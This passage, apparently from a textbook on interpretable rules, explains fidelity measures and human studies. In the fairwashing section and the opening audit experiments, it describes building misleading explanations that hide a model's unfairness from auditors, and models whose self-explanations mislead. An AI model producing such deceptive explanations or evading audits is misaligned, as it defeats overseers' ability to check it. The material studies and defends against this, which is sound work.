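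Two methods that use the model's internals, gradients and relevance patching, also improved accuracy by roughly three to five points when explanations were absent or misleading. A gradient measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if part of the input changed slightly. Relevance patching is a related way of scoring each part. It improved accuracy by about ten points when the agent saw only three decisions, and this gain shrank as the number of decisions grew.

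The other methods added nothing reliable. The logit lens reads vocabulary words from the model's layers, much as J-Miner does. Sparse autoencoders split the internal activity into thousands of separate features, and circuit tracing follows chains of features through the model. Zhong and colleagues examined the scores behind some of the methods to see why. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact they referred to, such as colour or price, and hardly at all on whether the tree used that fact. Whether the tree used the fact explained more than half of the variation in the relevance patching scores.

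For the largest trees, relevance patching made the agent much better at naming the facts that matter, but the agent still predicted only 61% of decisions, compared with 57% without patching. A constant answer could score up to 60% on some of these trees. The agent also had to work out the thresholds and the order of the questions, and ten decisions were not enough for that.

Zhong and colleagues also tested a program that uses no language model and no internal information. It generates small decision trees that fit the ten decisions, then combines their votes on each new case. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, and in the misleading condition its score was about the same as relevance patching's. However, the program had the advantage of being built around the correct rule family, which an auditor of an ordinary model would not know.

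### What planted trees leave open

Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. Their models follow short rules about clearly labelled facts, while an ordinary model may rely on factors not stated in the input and combine them in ways a small decision tree cannot represent.

The argument is reasonable for tree size, since a longer rule would be harder to find by any of these methods. It is weaker for methods that read words from a model's layers. With the planted trees, the input already states every relevant fact, so the agent learns nothing new from a method that reports what the model has detected. In J-Miner's tasks, detecting what is relevant is the main difficulty. The classifier has to recognise contempt in "dark" and "shameless", and signals read from its layers predicted its decisions far better than the words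 did. J-Miner also had between about 1,200 and 2,400 labelled texts for each of the six tasks, while the Pando agent had ten. A method could therefore fail on planted trees and still be useful for a model that reads ordinary prose.

The misleading explanations are also artificial. They mention none of the facts that the real rule uses, so they are fairly easy to expose. A more realistic explanation might cite three true reasons and omit a fourth, such as the applicant's nationality. It would match most of the model's decisions, and random test cases would seldom reveal the omission if nationality rarely changed the outcome. An auditor would have to suspect nationality and compare applications that differ only in nationality.

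## Measuring whether a rule is faithful

Fidelity is an average over test cases, so a high score can hide several kinds of failure, each of which needs its own check.

### When one decision is rare

Suppose a bank's model screens 1,000 card payments and blocks 20 of them. A readable rule also blocks 20, but only eight of those are payments the model blocked. The rule and the model disagree on 24 payments, so the rule's fidelity is 97.6%, which is lower than the 98% that a rule that never blocks anything would score.

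A common correction is kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the rule and the model would agree if the rule picked its 20 payments at random. Here it is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.08%, so κ = (97.60 − 96.08) / (100 − 96.08) = 0.39. The rule that blocks nothing has a kappa of 0. The readable rule scores higher because it found eight of the payments the model blocked, while a random choice would find 0.4 on average. It is also more useful to someone who wants to know what kinds of payments the model blocks, even though the rule that blocks nothing makes fewer errors.

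Kappa also has a drawback, because it depends on how rare the decision is. If a rule matches 90% of the model's blocks and 90% of its approvals, kappa is 0.80 when the model blocks half of all payments but 0.24 when it blocks 2%. Balanced accuracy, the measure used in the study of Italian bankruptcies, is 90% in both cases, but it doesn't show that in the second case the model blocked only 18 of every 116 payments the rule blocks. Publishing all four counts (both block, both approve, only the rule blocks, only the model blocks) is safest, since readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

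### When the errors fall on one group

Suppose a rule disagrees with a lender on 50 of 1,000 applications, so its fidelity is 95%. If 45 of those disagreements involve the 60 self-employed applicants, fidelity is 25% in that group and 99.5% for everyone else. Inconsistency in the lender's decisions could not explain a figure as low as 25%, because even a lender who tossed a coin would agree with the rule about half the time. The rule has the lender's treatment of self-employed applicants mostly backwards, and reversing its decisions for them would raise fidelity to 75% in that group and 98% overall.

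The obvious remedy is to report fidelity for each group separately, but estimates for small groups are imprecise. Under the earlier bound on chance error, the 95% margin for a rule chosen in advance is about 4 points with 1,000 cases and 16 points with 60. An analyst who checks 50 groups of 60 cases each and reports the worst needs a margin of 24 points. If nobody knows which groups to check, the analyst can fit a small tree that predicts where the rule and the teacher disagree, then test whether the pattern holds in new cases.

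### When new cases differ from the test cases

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that a rule can have perfect fidelity without using any of the factors the black box uses. In their example, the black box outputs yes when x₂ is at least 0, and the rule outputs yes when x₁ is at least 0. Their outputs always match on the test data because x₁ and x₂ are always equal there.

The trouble starts when the rule meets a population where the two factors come apart. If both follow a bell curve centred on 0 and have a correlation of r, the rule and the black box agree in a share of cases equal to

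½ + arcsin(r) / π

| Correlation between the two factors | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0 | 50% |

The rule and the black box are the same in every row. A fidelity score therefore depends on the population as well as on the rule and the black box, so a score from one hospital may not hold in another.

Invented cases cause a similar problem if they do not resemble real ones. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes how Slack and colleagues fooled LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that explain single decisions by querying a model about altered versions of a case. The altered versions often look unlike real records, so a company can build a model that detects them and gives fair outputs for them while it discriminates against real applicants.

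Testing on later records or on another site's records helps. The analyst can also state which cases the test covered. In *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2019) developed a way to write such a statement as a short rule. They were working on a related problem. If doctors always gave one drug to patients over 80, their records cannot show how another drug would have worked for those patients. The researchers' program, OverRule, scatters random points across the space of possible patients and learns a rule that separates these points from the real records. The rule must include a set share of the real patients while covering as little of the space as possible. A second rule then picks out the patients who had a reasonable chance of getting each treatment.

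The first of these rules could accompany any fidelity score. It can exclude extreme values and also odd combinations, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years of work experience. Oberst and colleagues found that their short rules were often about as accurate as black-box methods at identifying the covered patients.

### When several rules fit equally well

Suppose two rules are meant to reproduce 500 of a lender's decisions. Rule A, which uses income, disagrees with the lender on 40. Rule B, which uses postcode, disagrees on 43. The two rules give different answers for 33 applicants, and the lender's decision matches A for 18 of them and B for 15. Chance could easily produce that split. If an analyst publishes only rule A, readers will probably conclude that the lender looks at income, but the data barely favor income over postcode.

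The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first program to list every near-best tree. It works like GOSDT, except that it discards a group of trees only if none can come within a chosen percentage of the best total. On the COMPAS data, with a penalty of 0.005 per leaf and a tolerance of 15%, about 10¹² trees qualified. That is too many to store separately in memory, but TreeFARMS stores trees with shared parts compactly and can draw random samples from them.

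An analyst can use the list to measure how much each near-best tree depends on a factor such as income, then report the lowest and highest values. A large lowest value means that every near-best tree depends heavily on income, and a small highest value means that none does. If the values range from near zero to large, these data can't show whether the lender considers income. Even a factor that every near-best tree needs may be a proxy for something the analyst never recorded.

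Refitting the rule on different parts of the data is easier and reveals another weakness: how much the rule depends on the particular cases in the sample. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) did this with rules for predicting true outcomes. Two refits on breast tumour records produced rules that picked out almost the same patients, with the number picked out by both equal to 98.7% of the number picked out by at least one. Both rules used the largest perimeter and the number of dents in the cell outlines, but one added the variation in radius, while the other added the variation in area and a product of two further measurements.

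Some of these differences are superficial. Radius, perimeter and area all describe the size of a cell nucleus, so swapping one for another hardly changes the rule's meaning, but swapping race for postcode would change it a lot. In *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022), two short lists that predict reoffending on the COMPAS data have similar accuracy (62.5% and 60.9%) but differ widely on two measures of fairness between groups, so whoever decides which rule to publish can choose the one that looks better.

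### Choosing a rule in order to mislead

Suppose a lender's model approves 450 of 900 men and 20 of 100 women, a gap of 30 percentage points. The lender publishes a rule that matches every decision about men but also approves 30 women the model rejected. Both groups now appear to have a 50% approval rate, and the rule's fidelity is 97%.

There is a simple limit on this kind of deception. Within a group, the rule's approval rate can differ from the model's by no more than their rate of disagreement in that group. With an overall disagreement of D, and a smaller group that makes up a share m of all cases, the most the rule can hide is

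change in the gap ≤ D / m

In the example this is 0.03 / 0.10, or the full 30 percentage points. A rule that looks faithful can hide more unfairness when the group is smaller.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that a program can find such rules automatically. They modified CORELS, the search for optimal rule lists, to minimise

(1 − β) · disagreement + β · gap between groups + λ · number of rules

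and had it list 50 candidates for each setting. From the lists with no more than half the black box's gap, they picked the one with the highest fidelity. The black boxes were random forests, which combine many decision trees.

| Data | Gap in the black box | Gap in the chosen rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income level, women and men | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, black and white defendants | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

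An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important factor in the income model and the least important in the rule. The reoffending rule is less convincing as a deception because it gets a quarter of the model's decisions wrong, which any auditor who asked for its fidelity would notice.

Explanations of single decisions made deception even easier. The researchers took women whom the income model had rejected and whose closest matches in the data showed a gap of more than 0.05. For each woman, the program found a rule that also rejected her but had no gap among those matches.

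Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) ran a larger study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, with four datasets and four kinds of black box. Weighted-sum formulas could halve the gap while keeping fidelity above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for COMPAS and 90% for credit-card default. The credit-card figure means little, because those black boxes had gaps of at most four points to begin with. The formulas did about as well on people whose data had not been used to fit them, so auditors would usually not detect the deception by testing a second batch of cases. One formula, built to make a neural network look fair, matched it on 95% of the income cases and matched three other models on 93% to 95%, so a company could replace its model and still use the same formula to defend it.

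Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such rules change people's minds. They asked 47 law students which facts a model for bail decisions should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two. They adapted MUSE, the program that writes two-level rules, to produce three descriptions of this model. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one description, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

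| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| A rule with all four facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| A rule with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| A rule with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the difference between 70% and 88% may be due to chance. The difference between rules that mention race and gender and rules that don't is far too large to be chance, and the students' written reasons support this. All the students had read a warning that the descriptions showed correlations, not causes. The study gives no score for a rule that always gives the same verdict, so it is hard to tell how much of the 98% comes from imitating the model rather than from one verdict being common.

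### Catching a misleading rule

As a remedy, Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students ask the program to describe the model separately for each race or gender. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few for a reliable percentage, but the method is sensible because the person asking chooses the groups.

Aïvodji and colleagues proposed measuring how much a rule can misrepresent a model's fairness while still closely matching its outputs. An auditor sets a minimum fidelity and, among the rules that meet it, searches for those with the smallest and largest fairness gaps. If the range is wide, a small gap in a published rule is weak evidence that the model is fair. The range was wider for the income data than for COMPAS, which fits the finding that misleading formulas kept higher fidelity on the income data.

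Another defence is to compare the rule's errors across groups. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test for this called FRAUD-Detect. For each group, it calculates the share of people the rule approves, first among those the model approved and then among those the model refused. In the lending example, the model refused 80 women, and the rule approves 30 of them. It approves none of the men the model refused. A rule built honestly also makes mistakes, but it should make them at similar rates in both groups. FRAUD-Detect combines the differences between groups into one number and flags the rule if that number exceeds a threshold.

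The threshold can't be zero, because an honest rule also understates unfairness. Suppose a rule approves a share t of the people whom the model approved and a share f of those whom it refused, with the same rates in both groups. Then

gap in the rule = (t − f) × gap in the model

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a gap of 30 points shrinks to 24 even if no one intends to deceive. Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested companies that know about the detector and try to stay under its threshold. For one COMPAS model with a gap of 0.214, a dishonest company could present a formula with no gap when the threshold was 0.2, but the formula's gap had to be at least 0.107 when the threshold was 0.1.

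FRAUD-Detect needs the model's real decisions and each person's group. Anyone who has those can calculate the model's gap without a rule, so the test's main use is to show that a company's explanation is dishonest.

Both methods work only if the company supplies its real decisions. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) checks a company's answers against a second, imperfect source of data. The detection rate ranged from 37%, when the company changed as few answers as possible, to 80%, when it changed answers at random. A company can also behave well during an audit and change its model afterwards. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) proves that larger audits reduce the scope for this kind of manipulation but do not eliminate it. When several auditors share the work, one dishonest participant can make a language model look fair to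 the others, according to *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026). Each false report looks plausible by itself, but the dishonest participant has to keep adjusting its reports to cancel out the honest ones, and the proposed defence checks for that pattern.

### Changing one factor at a time

A rule with high fidelity gives the same answers as its teacher, but it may respond differently when an input is changed. A single altered case can reveal this difference, while no number of ordinary test cases could. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, for example, raising x₂ from −1 to 1 while keeping x₁ at −1 changes the black box's decision but not the rule's.

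*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, September 2026) used this kind of test to compare language models with people. In a benchmark of about 140,000 questions, twelve models chose between a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a jar of jam. Some questions presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine errand. People pick the premium version more often when they are treating themselves, and so did all twelve models. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose it.

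In one theory of human choice, the shift happens because a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. To test this, Sun and colleagues kept the product descriptions fixed while raising the premium price in ten steps, up to double. In separate questions, they kept prices fixed and varied the quality in the description. They could measure the effects for ten of the models, with five ways of suggesting a treat. Only 26% of the combinations of model and suggestion changed in both predicted directions, while 12% changed in the opposite direction on both and 62% matched one prediction.

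Two coin tosses would both come up heads 25% of the time, so the match with the theory is poor, although the models responded consistently to price and quality. Someone who saw only the choices would have concluded that the models decide as people do. However, Sun and colleagues did not ask people the same questions. They took the human side of the comparison from the theory and earlier experiments, so part of the mismatch could be a fault in the theory.

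The same approach can test a readable rule:

1. Take a real case and record the decisions of the teacher and the rule.
2. Change one factor, keep everything else the same, and record both decisions again.
3. Repeat this for many cases and for every factor of interest.
4. For each factor, count how often the teacher's decision changed, and in how many of those cases the rule's decision changed in the same direction.

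The last step needs care because most alterations have no effect. Suppose an auditor alters the nationality on 500 applications and the lender's model changes its decision on eight. A rule that ignores nationality never changes its decision, so it responds as the model does in 492 of 500 cases, or 98.4%. The useful figure is the share of the eight changed decisions that the rule predicted, which is zero.

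Changing one factor at a time can also miss factors that matter only together. In the emergency department example, a 60-year-old with normal oxygen and no fever goes home. Adding a fever or changing the age to 75 does not alter that decision, but doing both gets the patient admitted. It helps to start from varied cases and to change some factors in pairs. Some changes produce people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the teacher's answer for such a person may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

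A lender could pass the nationality test, in which only the applicant's nationality is changed, and still discriminate through postcode. The test shows which inputs change a decision, but an auditor also needs to compare approval rates to see which groups are approved less often. People are harder to test this way than models, because a loan officer who sees the same application twice with different nationalities will probably guess the purpose. Researchers can instead show each version to different officers, but this gives only an average effect, not any one officer's rule.

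### When the teacher gives scores

Many models give each case a score, and a person sets the cut-off. A bank might refuse the riskiest 5% of applicants this year and the riskiest 10% next year. A rule that matches the teacher's yes-or-no decisions at one cut-off may not match them at another, so the analyst should check rank fidelity, which is whether the rule puts cases in the same order as the teacher.

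The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of cases. If the teacher ranks four applicants A, B, C, D and the rule ranks them A, C, B, D, they agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse. A version called tau-b allows for ties:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

Here C is the number of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings, D is the number ordered differently, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in only one ranking.

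In August 2026, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, showed how to predict rank fidelity before simplifying a formula. Their teacher is itself an equation, which multiplies together the features of a loan or payment, each raised to some power. Taking logarithms turns it into a weighted sum. One of their simplified rules keeps only the most important features and replaces each weight with +1 or −1, which gives instructions like "predict default when interest received is high and total payment is low". If β holds the original weights, d the simplified ones, and Σ records how the logged features vary together, the correlation between the two scores is

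ρ = βᵀΣd / √(βᵀΣβ · dᵀΣd)

If the logged features follow a bell-shaped distribution, or a similar one, tau is then

τ = (2/π) · arcsin(ρ)

For two uncorrelated features with equal variation and weights of 3 and 1, ρ is 4 / √20 = 0.89 and tau is 0.70, so the simple rule orders about 85% of pairs correctly. With weights of 10 and 1, tau falls to 0.56, because dropping the weights changes the ordering more when one feature dominates.

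Lumadjeng and colleagues fitted the equation five times on each of four datasets and compared the predictions with the results on new cases.

| Dataset | Average predicted tau | Average observed tau-b | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 0.578 | 0.568 | 0.024 |
| Credit-card default | 0.731 | 0.744 | 0.019 |
| Card fraud | 0.614 | 0.614 | 0.008 |
| Online account fraud (Fraudecom) | 0.759 | 0.831 | 0.236 |

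The two averages for Fraudecom look fairly close only because errors in opposite directions cancel. In three of the five fits, the formula predicts a tau of about 0.82, but the observed value was about 0.98. In another, it predicts 0.85, but the observed value was 0.44. The dominant features in that dataset are counts with few possible values, such as how many times an IP address is shared, so many scores are tied, and tau-b accounts for ties while correlation does not. An analyst with data like these should calculate tau-b directly, which takes little effort once the simple rule exists. The prediction is more useful for explaining why a simplification will do damage than for saving time.

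A rule can also be useful without closely reproducing the full equation's ranking. For credit-card default, the simple rule identified defaulters as well as the full equation, although its tau-b was only 0.744. For loan default, where tau-b was 0.568, the standard measure of how well a score identifies rare cases fell from 0.886 with the full equation to 0.642 with the simple rule.

Tau averages over all pairs, so it can stay high despite errors at the top of the list, where they often matter most. Suppose a rule ranks 10,000 customers exactly as the teacher does, except that it reverses the order of the riskiest 100. Tau is still 0.9998, but if the bank investigates only the ten customers ranked riskiest, the rule's ten and the teacher's ten have no one in common.

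## Testing whether the rules help people

Suppose the emergency department gives a new nurse its three-condition admission rule. A researcher could test whether the nurse can apply the rule, whether she can predict the hospital doctors' decisions, or whether her own decisions improve. These tests can give different results. If she applies the rule perfectly, she will still mispredict the doctors for the 7% of patients on whom they disagree with it. Even if she predicts the doctors well, her own decisions may not improve, either because she already admitted the same patients or because the doctors were wrong.

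Questions about the rule and questions about the doctors both measure simulatability, which is how well a person who has a rule can predict the output of that rule or of the model it describes. Measuring whether people make better decisions requires a separate test.

### Working out what a rule decides

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested which features of a rule set slow readers down. They wrote the rule sets by hand and recruited readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The rules described the tastes or the medicines of imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from experience. One rule, for example, might list the foods an alien wants when it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. Each participant did three kinds of task:

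- predict what the system would recommend for an alien
- check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules
- say whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right

The researchers varied the length of the rule sets from two to ten lines and the number of terms in each outcome from two to five. In separate experiments, they varied how many times the relevant facts appeared (two to five) and how many new concepts, or recurring combinations of facts, the rules used (one to five). In the emergency department, for example, "frail" might mean "70 or older, or living alone". The rule set could define the word once and reuse it, or spell out the combination each time.

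Lage, Chen and colleagues also report in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rule set | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each outcome | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
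| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 1.9 | 0.9 |

After correction for multiple tests, the effects of new concepts were reliable for both medicines and recipes. According to the published p-values, the effects of length were reliable only for medicines, although the accompanying text says only for recipes. The effect of repetition was not reliable for either.

Lage and colleagues conclude that new concepts slow people down most, then length, then repetition. The order of the last two depends on the ranges they tested. Eight more lines added eight or nine seconds, and three more repetitions added three to six, but a single repetition added about as much time as a single line. Participants had to work through every new concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that did not mention the alien's circumstances, which may partly explain why new concepts slowed them more than length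 did.

The researchers had expected named concepts to help readers and were surprised to find that they hindered them. They suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. The names were also new to the readers, who had to look them up. A doctor already knows what "sepsis" means, so a familiar term like that could save time. This is a reason to be careful about having a program shorten rules with made-up concepts, even though doing so reduces the number of predicates.

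None of these changes had a reliable effect on accuracy. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed. They excluded anyone who failed to answer every question correctly in at least one of two practice sets, and six people who took more than five minutes on a single question. This left 367 of the 900 recruits. Longer rules might cause more mistakes among the people they excluded, or among nurses at the end of a shift.

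The kind of question mattered more. People took between 9 and 21 seconds longer to say whether a changed fact would make a difference than to predict a recommendation. In the experiments on length, their odds of answering correctly were also about a quarter as high for medicines and a fifth as high for recipes. This is a problem for auditors, who need to answer questions of this type, such as "would the decision be different if the applicant were a man?" Even an auditor who can read a rule easily may do better by running both versions of the case through it than by answering from inspection.

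There is less evidence about which form of rule is easiest to use. Lage and colleagues cite Huysmans and colleagues (2011), who found that people preferred decision tables for credit scoring and were more accurate with them than with the other forms tested. They also cite Subramanian and colleagues (1992), who found that people preferred trees to tables for games. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec found that readers described the decisions of unordered rule sets faster and more accurately than those of ordered lists, where each line depends on the ones above it. These results come from different tasks, so they don't give a general ranking.

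### Predicting the model that the rule describes

A reader who uses a rule to predict a model can go wrong by misapplying the rule or by applying it correctly where it differs from the model. Let s be the share of cases in which the reader applies the rule correctly, and F the rule's fidelity. If there are two possible decisions and the two kinds of error are independent, the reader predicts the model correctly in a share of cases equal to

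s · F + (1 − s) · (1 − F)

The second part appears because a reader who misapplies a wrong rule ends up with the model's decision. With s = 95% and F = 90%, the reader matches the model 86% of the time. If the errors are not independent, the figure can range from 85% to 95%.

This gives a way to choose between a shorter rule and a more faithful one. In the emergency department example, the one-condition rule had a fidelity of 90% and the three-condition rule 93%. Suppose nurses never misapply the one-condition rule. The longer rule then helps them predict the doctors better only if 0.93s + 0.07(1 − s) is more than 0.90, which requires them to apply it correctly at least 96.5% of the time, so misreading it in about 3.5% of cases would cancel the gain in fidelity.

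Leaving too much out of a rule can also hurt readers' understanding. Lage and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kulesza and colleagues (2013) varied the accuracy and completeness of explanations of a recommendation system. Completeness was important for forming an accurate picture of the system. Lage and colleagues also cite other studies that found larger models can be easier to interpret, although one on house prices found that longer models were harder to simulate. A very short rule is easy to apply, but someone who wants to know what the model does also needs to know about the cases the rule gets wrong.

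A study of this kind has to score people's answers against the model's decisions, because scoring them against the rule measures only how well people can read it. It also needs a comparison group that sees some of the model's decisions but no rule, because people may predict the model fairly well without the rule. In the Pando experiments, for example, the investigating agent was right 82% of the time with honest explanations and 73% of the time without them.

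### Flowcharts for the monkey's tree

Skirzyński and colleagues tested whether people plan better with the rules that AI-Interpret found by simplifying an optimal policy. They turned the rules for the three versions of the monkey task into flowcharts. A player picks a hidden node and answers questions about it, such as whether it is on the highest level, until the flowchart leads to "Click it" or "Don't click it". When every remaining node leads to "Don't click it", the player stops clicking and moves the monkey.

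They ran one experiment for each version and assigned players at random to play ten rounds with or without the flowchart. After excluding people who never clicked or who repeatedly failed the quizzes, they had 157, 146 and 119 players. For each player they calculated two figures:

- Agreement is the share of clicks that the flowchart allows. If the player clicked less often than the flowchart's strategy does on average, each missing click counted as a disagreement.
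- The expected score is the total of the revealed values on the player's best path, minus the fees for clicking. Hidden nodes are worth zero on average, so this removes the luck of what the monkey finds on the way up.

The table gives the medians. The last column shows the average return when a computer follows the same rule exactly.

| Version | Agreement without flowchart | Agreement with flowchart | Score without flowchart | Score with flowchart | Rule's own return |
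|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing (large amounts at the end nodes) | 46.6% | 74.1% | 33.25 | 36.80 | 39.17 |
| Decreasing (large amounts at the first level) | 44.7% | 65.7% | 22.85 | 24.45 | 28.47 |
| Constant (same amounts everywhere) | 33.5% | 54.0% | 4.00 | 6.20 | 7.03 |

Agreement rose significantly in all three versions. Scores rose significantly in the increasing and constant versions, but the gain in the decreasing version was not significant (p = 0.14). Skirzyński and colleagues point out that most people already look at the nearest rewards first, which is the right approach in the decreasing version, so the flowchart could not help them much.

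In the increasing version, the flowchart raised the average score by 6.1 points and the median by 3.6. The average probably rose more because the flowchart helped some players who would otherwise have done very badly. The constant version showed the largest relative improvement, at 55%, but it needed the most preparation. Players first practised answering the flowchart's questions until they were right at least 75% of the time, and the experiment took an average of 51 minutes, compared with about 10 for the increasing version.

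Many people did not follow the flowcharts closely. Agreement was above 80% for 48% of players in the increasing version, 37% in the decreasing version and 25% in the constant version. The result for the decreasing version is surprising, because its rule is just to reveal the three first-level nodes and stop. The format may partly explain this result, because a flowchart with questions about one node at a time turns a three-click instruction into a series of separate decisions, and the player has to infer when to stop. The experiments did not compare the flowchart with the same advice in a single sentence.

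Some of the disagreement may have been good play. In the decreasing version, stopping at the first 48 earns more than following the rule, but a player who finds a 48 on the first click and stops has two missing clicks and only 33% agreement.

### What the players were paid for

The groups with and without flowcharts also had different instructions and incentives. Skirzyński and colleagues told the flowchart groups to follow the flowchart and paid them according to how closely they did so. In the constant version, these players gained ten cents for each click that was consistent with the flowchart and lost ten cents for each click that wasn't. The researchers told the control groups to use their own strategies and paid them two cents for every dollar they scored in the game.

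The agreement figures therefore show that people can follow the flowcharts to some extent when paid to, but not whether they would choose to. The effect on scores is harder to interpret, because the payment could have biased it in either direction. Players paid for agreement had no direct reason to care about their scores, which could make the flowcharts look less useful than they are. But the payment may also have made them use advice they would otherwise have ignored. Paying both groups for their scores would have settled this.

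The experiments still suggest that an employer who provides a flowchart and rewards staff for using it could expect better decisions in tasks like the increasing and constant versions. There is less evidence that displaying the flowchart without rewarding its use would help.

### Flowcharts against feedback

In a fourth experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues compared the flowcharts with performance feedback, which they describe as the usual way of training people to decide better. Across the three versions of the task, 214 players received a flowchart and 226 feedback. After the monkey's first move, players in the feedback group saw either "Good job!" or a message giving the direction the monkey should have taken. A wrong move also froze the game for a time proportional to the points lost.

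The median score was 20.10 with flowcharts and 14.25 with feedback, and median agreement was 49.8% with flowcharts and 34.9% with feedback. These figures combine versions with very different scales, so the results for each version are more informative. The flowchart group scored significantly higher in the increasing and constant versions, but there was almost no sign of a difference in the decreasing version (p = 0.94). The feedback group did not catch up over the ten rounds.

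This feedback was a weak comparison for the flowcharts. It was based on comparing the player's first move with the best path on the whole tree, including nodes the player had not revealed. A player could plan perfectly, choose the best path on the available evidence, and still be told they should have gone left because an unrevealed node held a 48. The feedback also did not cover which nodes to reveal or when to stop, the decisions the flowcharts address. Comparing the flowcharts with feedback on each click, which the researchers used in other work on the same task, would have been a stronger test.

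This experiment compares a decision aid with a teaching method, because players could see the flowchart throughout the test rounds. A fair comparison of what people learned would require removing the flowchart before measuring their scores.

### Choosing one tip for its effect on the person

A whole strategy contains a lot that people already do. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, look instead for the one piece of advice that would help most. Their tips start as single rules of the form "if the situation meets condition ψ, take action a". The best tip is the ρ that maximises

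J(π_H ⊕ ρ)

Here J is the return of a policy and π_H is the policy people follow now. The symbol ⊕ means that the person takes the tip's action wherever the tip applies and follows π_H everywhere else. Unlike AI-Interpret's objective, this one measures only how much the tip improves the person's return, not how much of the teacher it describes.

The direct way to find the best tip would be to run an experiment on every candidate, which would cost too much. Bastani and colleagues estimate the gain from records of people working without tips. Let V*(s) be the best possible return from situation s, and Q*(s, a) the return from taking action a there and playing perfectly afterwards. The amount by which any policy π falls short of the optimal policy π* is

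J(π*) − J(π) = expected sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s)) over the situations that π reaches

Each term in the sum is the cost of one imperfect action. The same formula, which comes from the work on VIPER, applies to the person with the tip and without it. If people reach roughly the same situations in both cases, subtracting one equation from the other removes V*(s) and leaves

gain from the tip ≈ average over recorded games of the sum of Q*(s, action with the tip) − Q*(s, action the person took)

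The program calculates this for every candidate and keeps the tip with the largest gain.

For example, suppose players in 100 recorded games made mistake A 200 times and mistake B 50 times. Each A added half a step to the game, and each B added five. Correcting A would save an average of one step per game, and correcting B would save 2.5. A program that looked for the most frequent difference from the optimal policy would choose a tip about A, while this one chooses a tip about B.

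The estimate is least reliable when following a tip leads people into unfamiliar situations, because someone who takes one excellent action may not know what to do next. Under this formula, replacing a person's action with an optimal one never has a negative gain, but in the experiments one tip taken from the optimal strategy made people slower.

### The virtual kitchen

Bastani and colleagues tested their tips in a game where the player manages a kitchen and must complete four burger orders in as few time steps as possible. Each burger needs chopping, cooking and plating, in that order. Workers differ in how many steps they take to do each job, and players discover these differences only by assigning jobs to them.

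| Worker | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

In the normal version, players had all three workers for three rounds. In the disrupted version, they had all three for two rounds and then played four rounds without the chef. The best possible times are 20 steps with the chef and 34 without.

The researchers first recorded 183 people playing the normal version and 172 playing the disrupted version without tips. They trained a neural network by trial and error to play well, estimated Q* from its play, and searched for tips that would help the slowest quarter of players. They discarded tips that applied in fewer than 10% of recorded situations, and those that contradicted the trained network more than half the time. (Searching for tips that would help all the players gave the same results.)

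The finished tips are simplified versions of the if-then rules in the formula. Rules such as "if the first burger needs cooking and the server is free, assign it to the server" were too complicated for players, so the program merged similar rules into instructions such as "server should cook twice". That instruction leaves out when the server should cook. In early trials, players also could not cope with combinations of tips, even when all the tips were correct.

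The researchers then randomly assigned new players (1,317 in the normal version and 1,011 in the disrupted one) to receive no tip or one of three tips. The three were the program's tip, the tip that earlier players most often recommended from a list, and a tip chosen by a simpler program that looked for frequent differences between people's choices and the optimal policy.

| Source of the tip | With the chef | Without the chef |
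|---|---|---|
| Largest estimated gain | Chef should never plate | Server should cook twice |
| Earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | Server should cook once |
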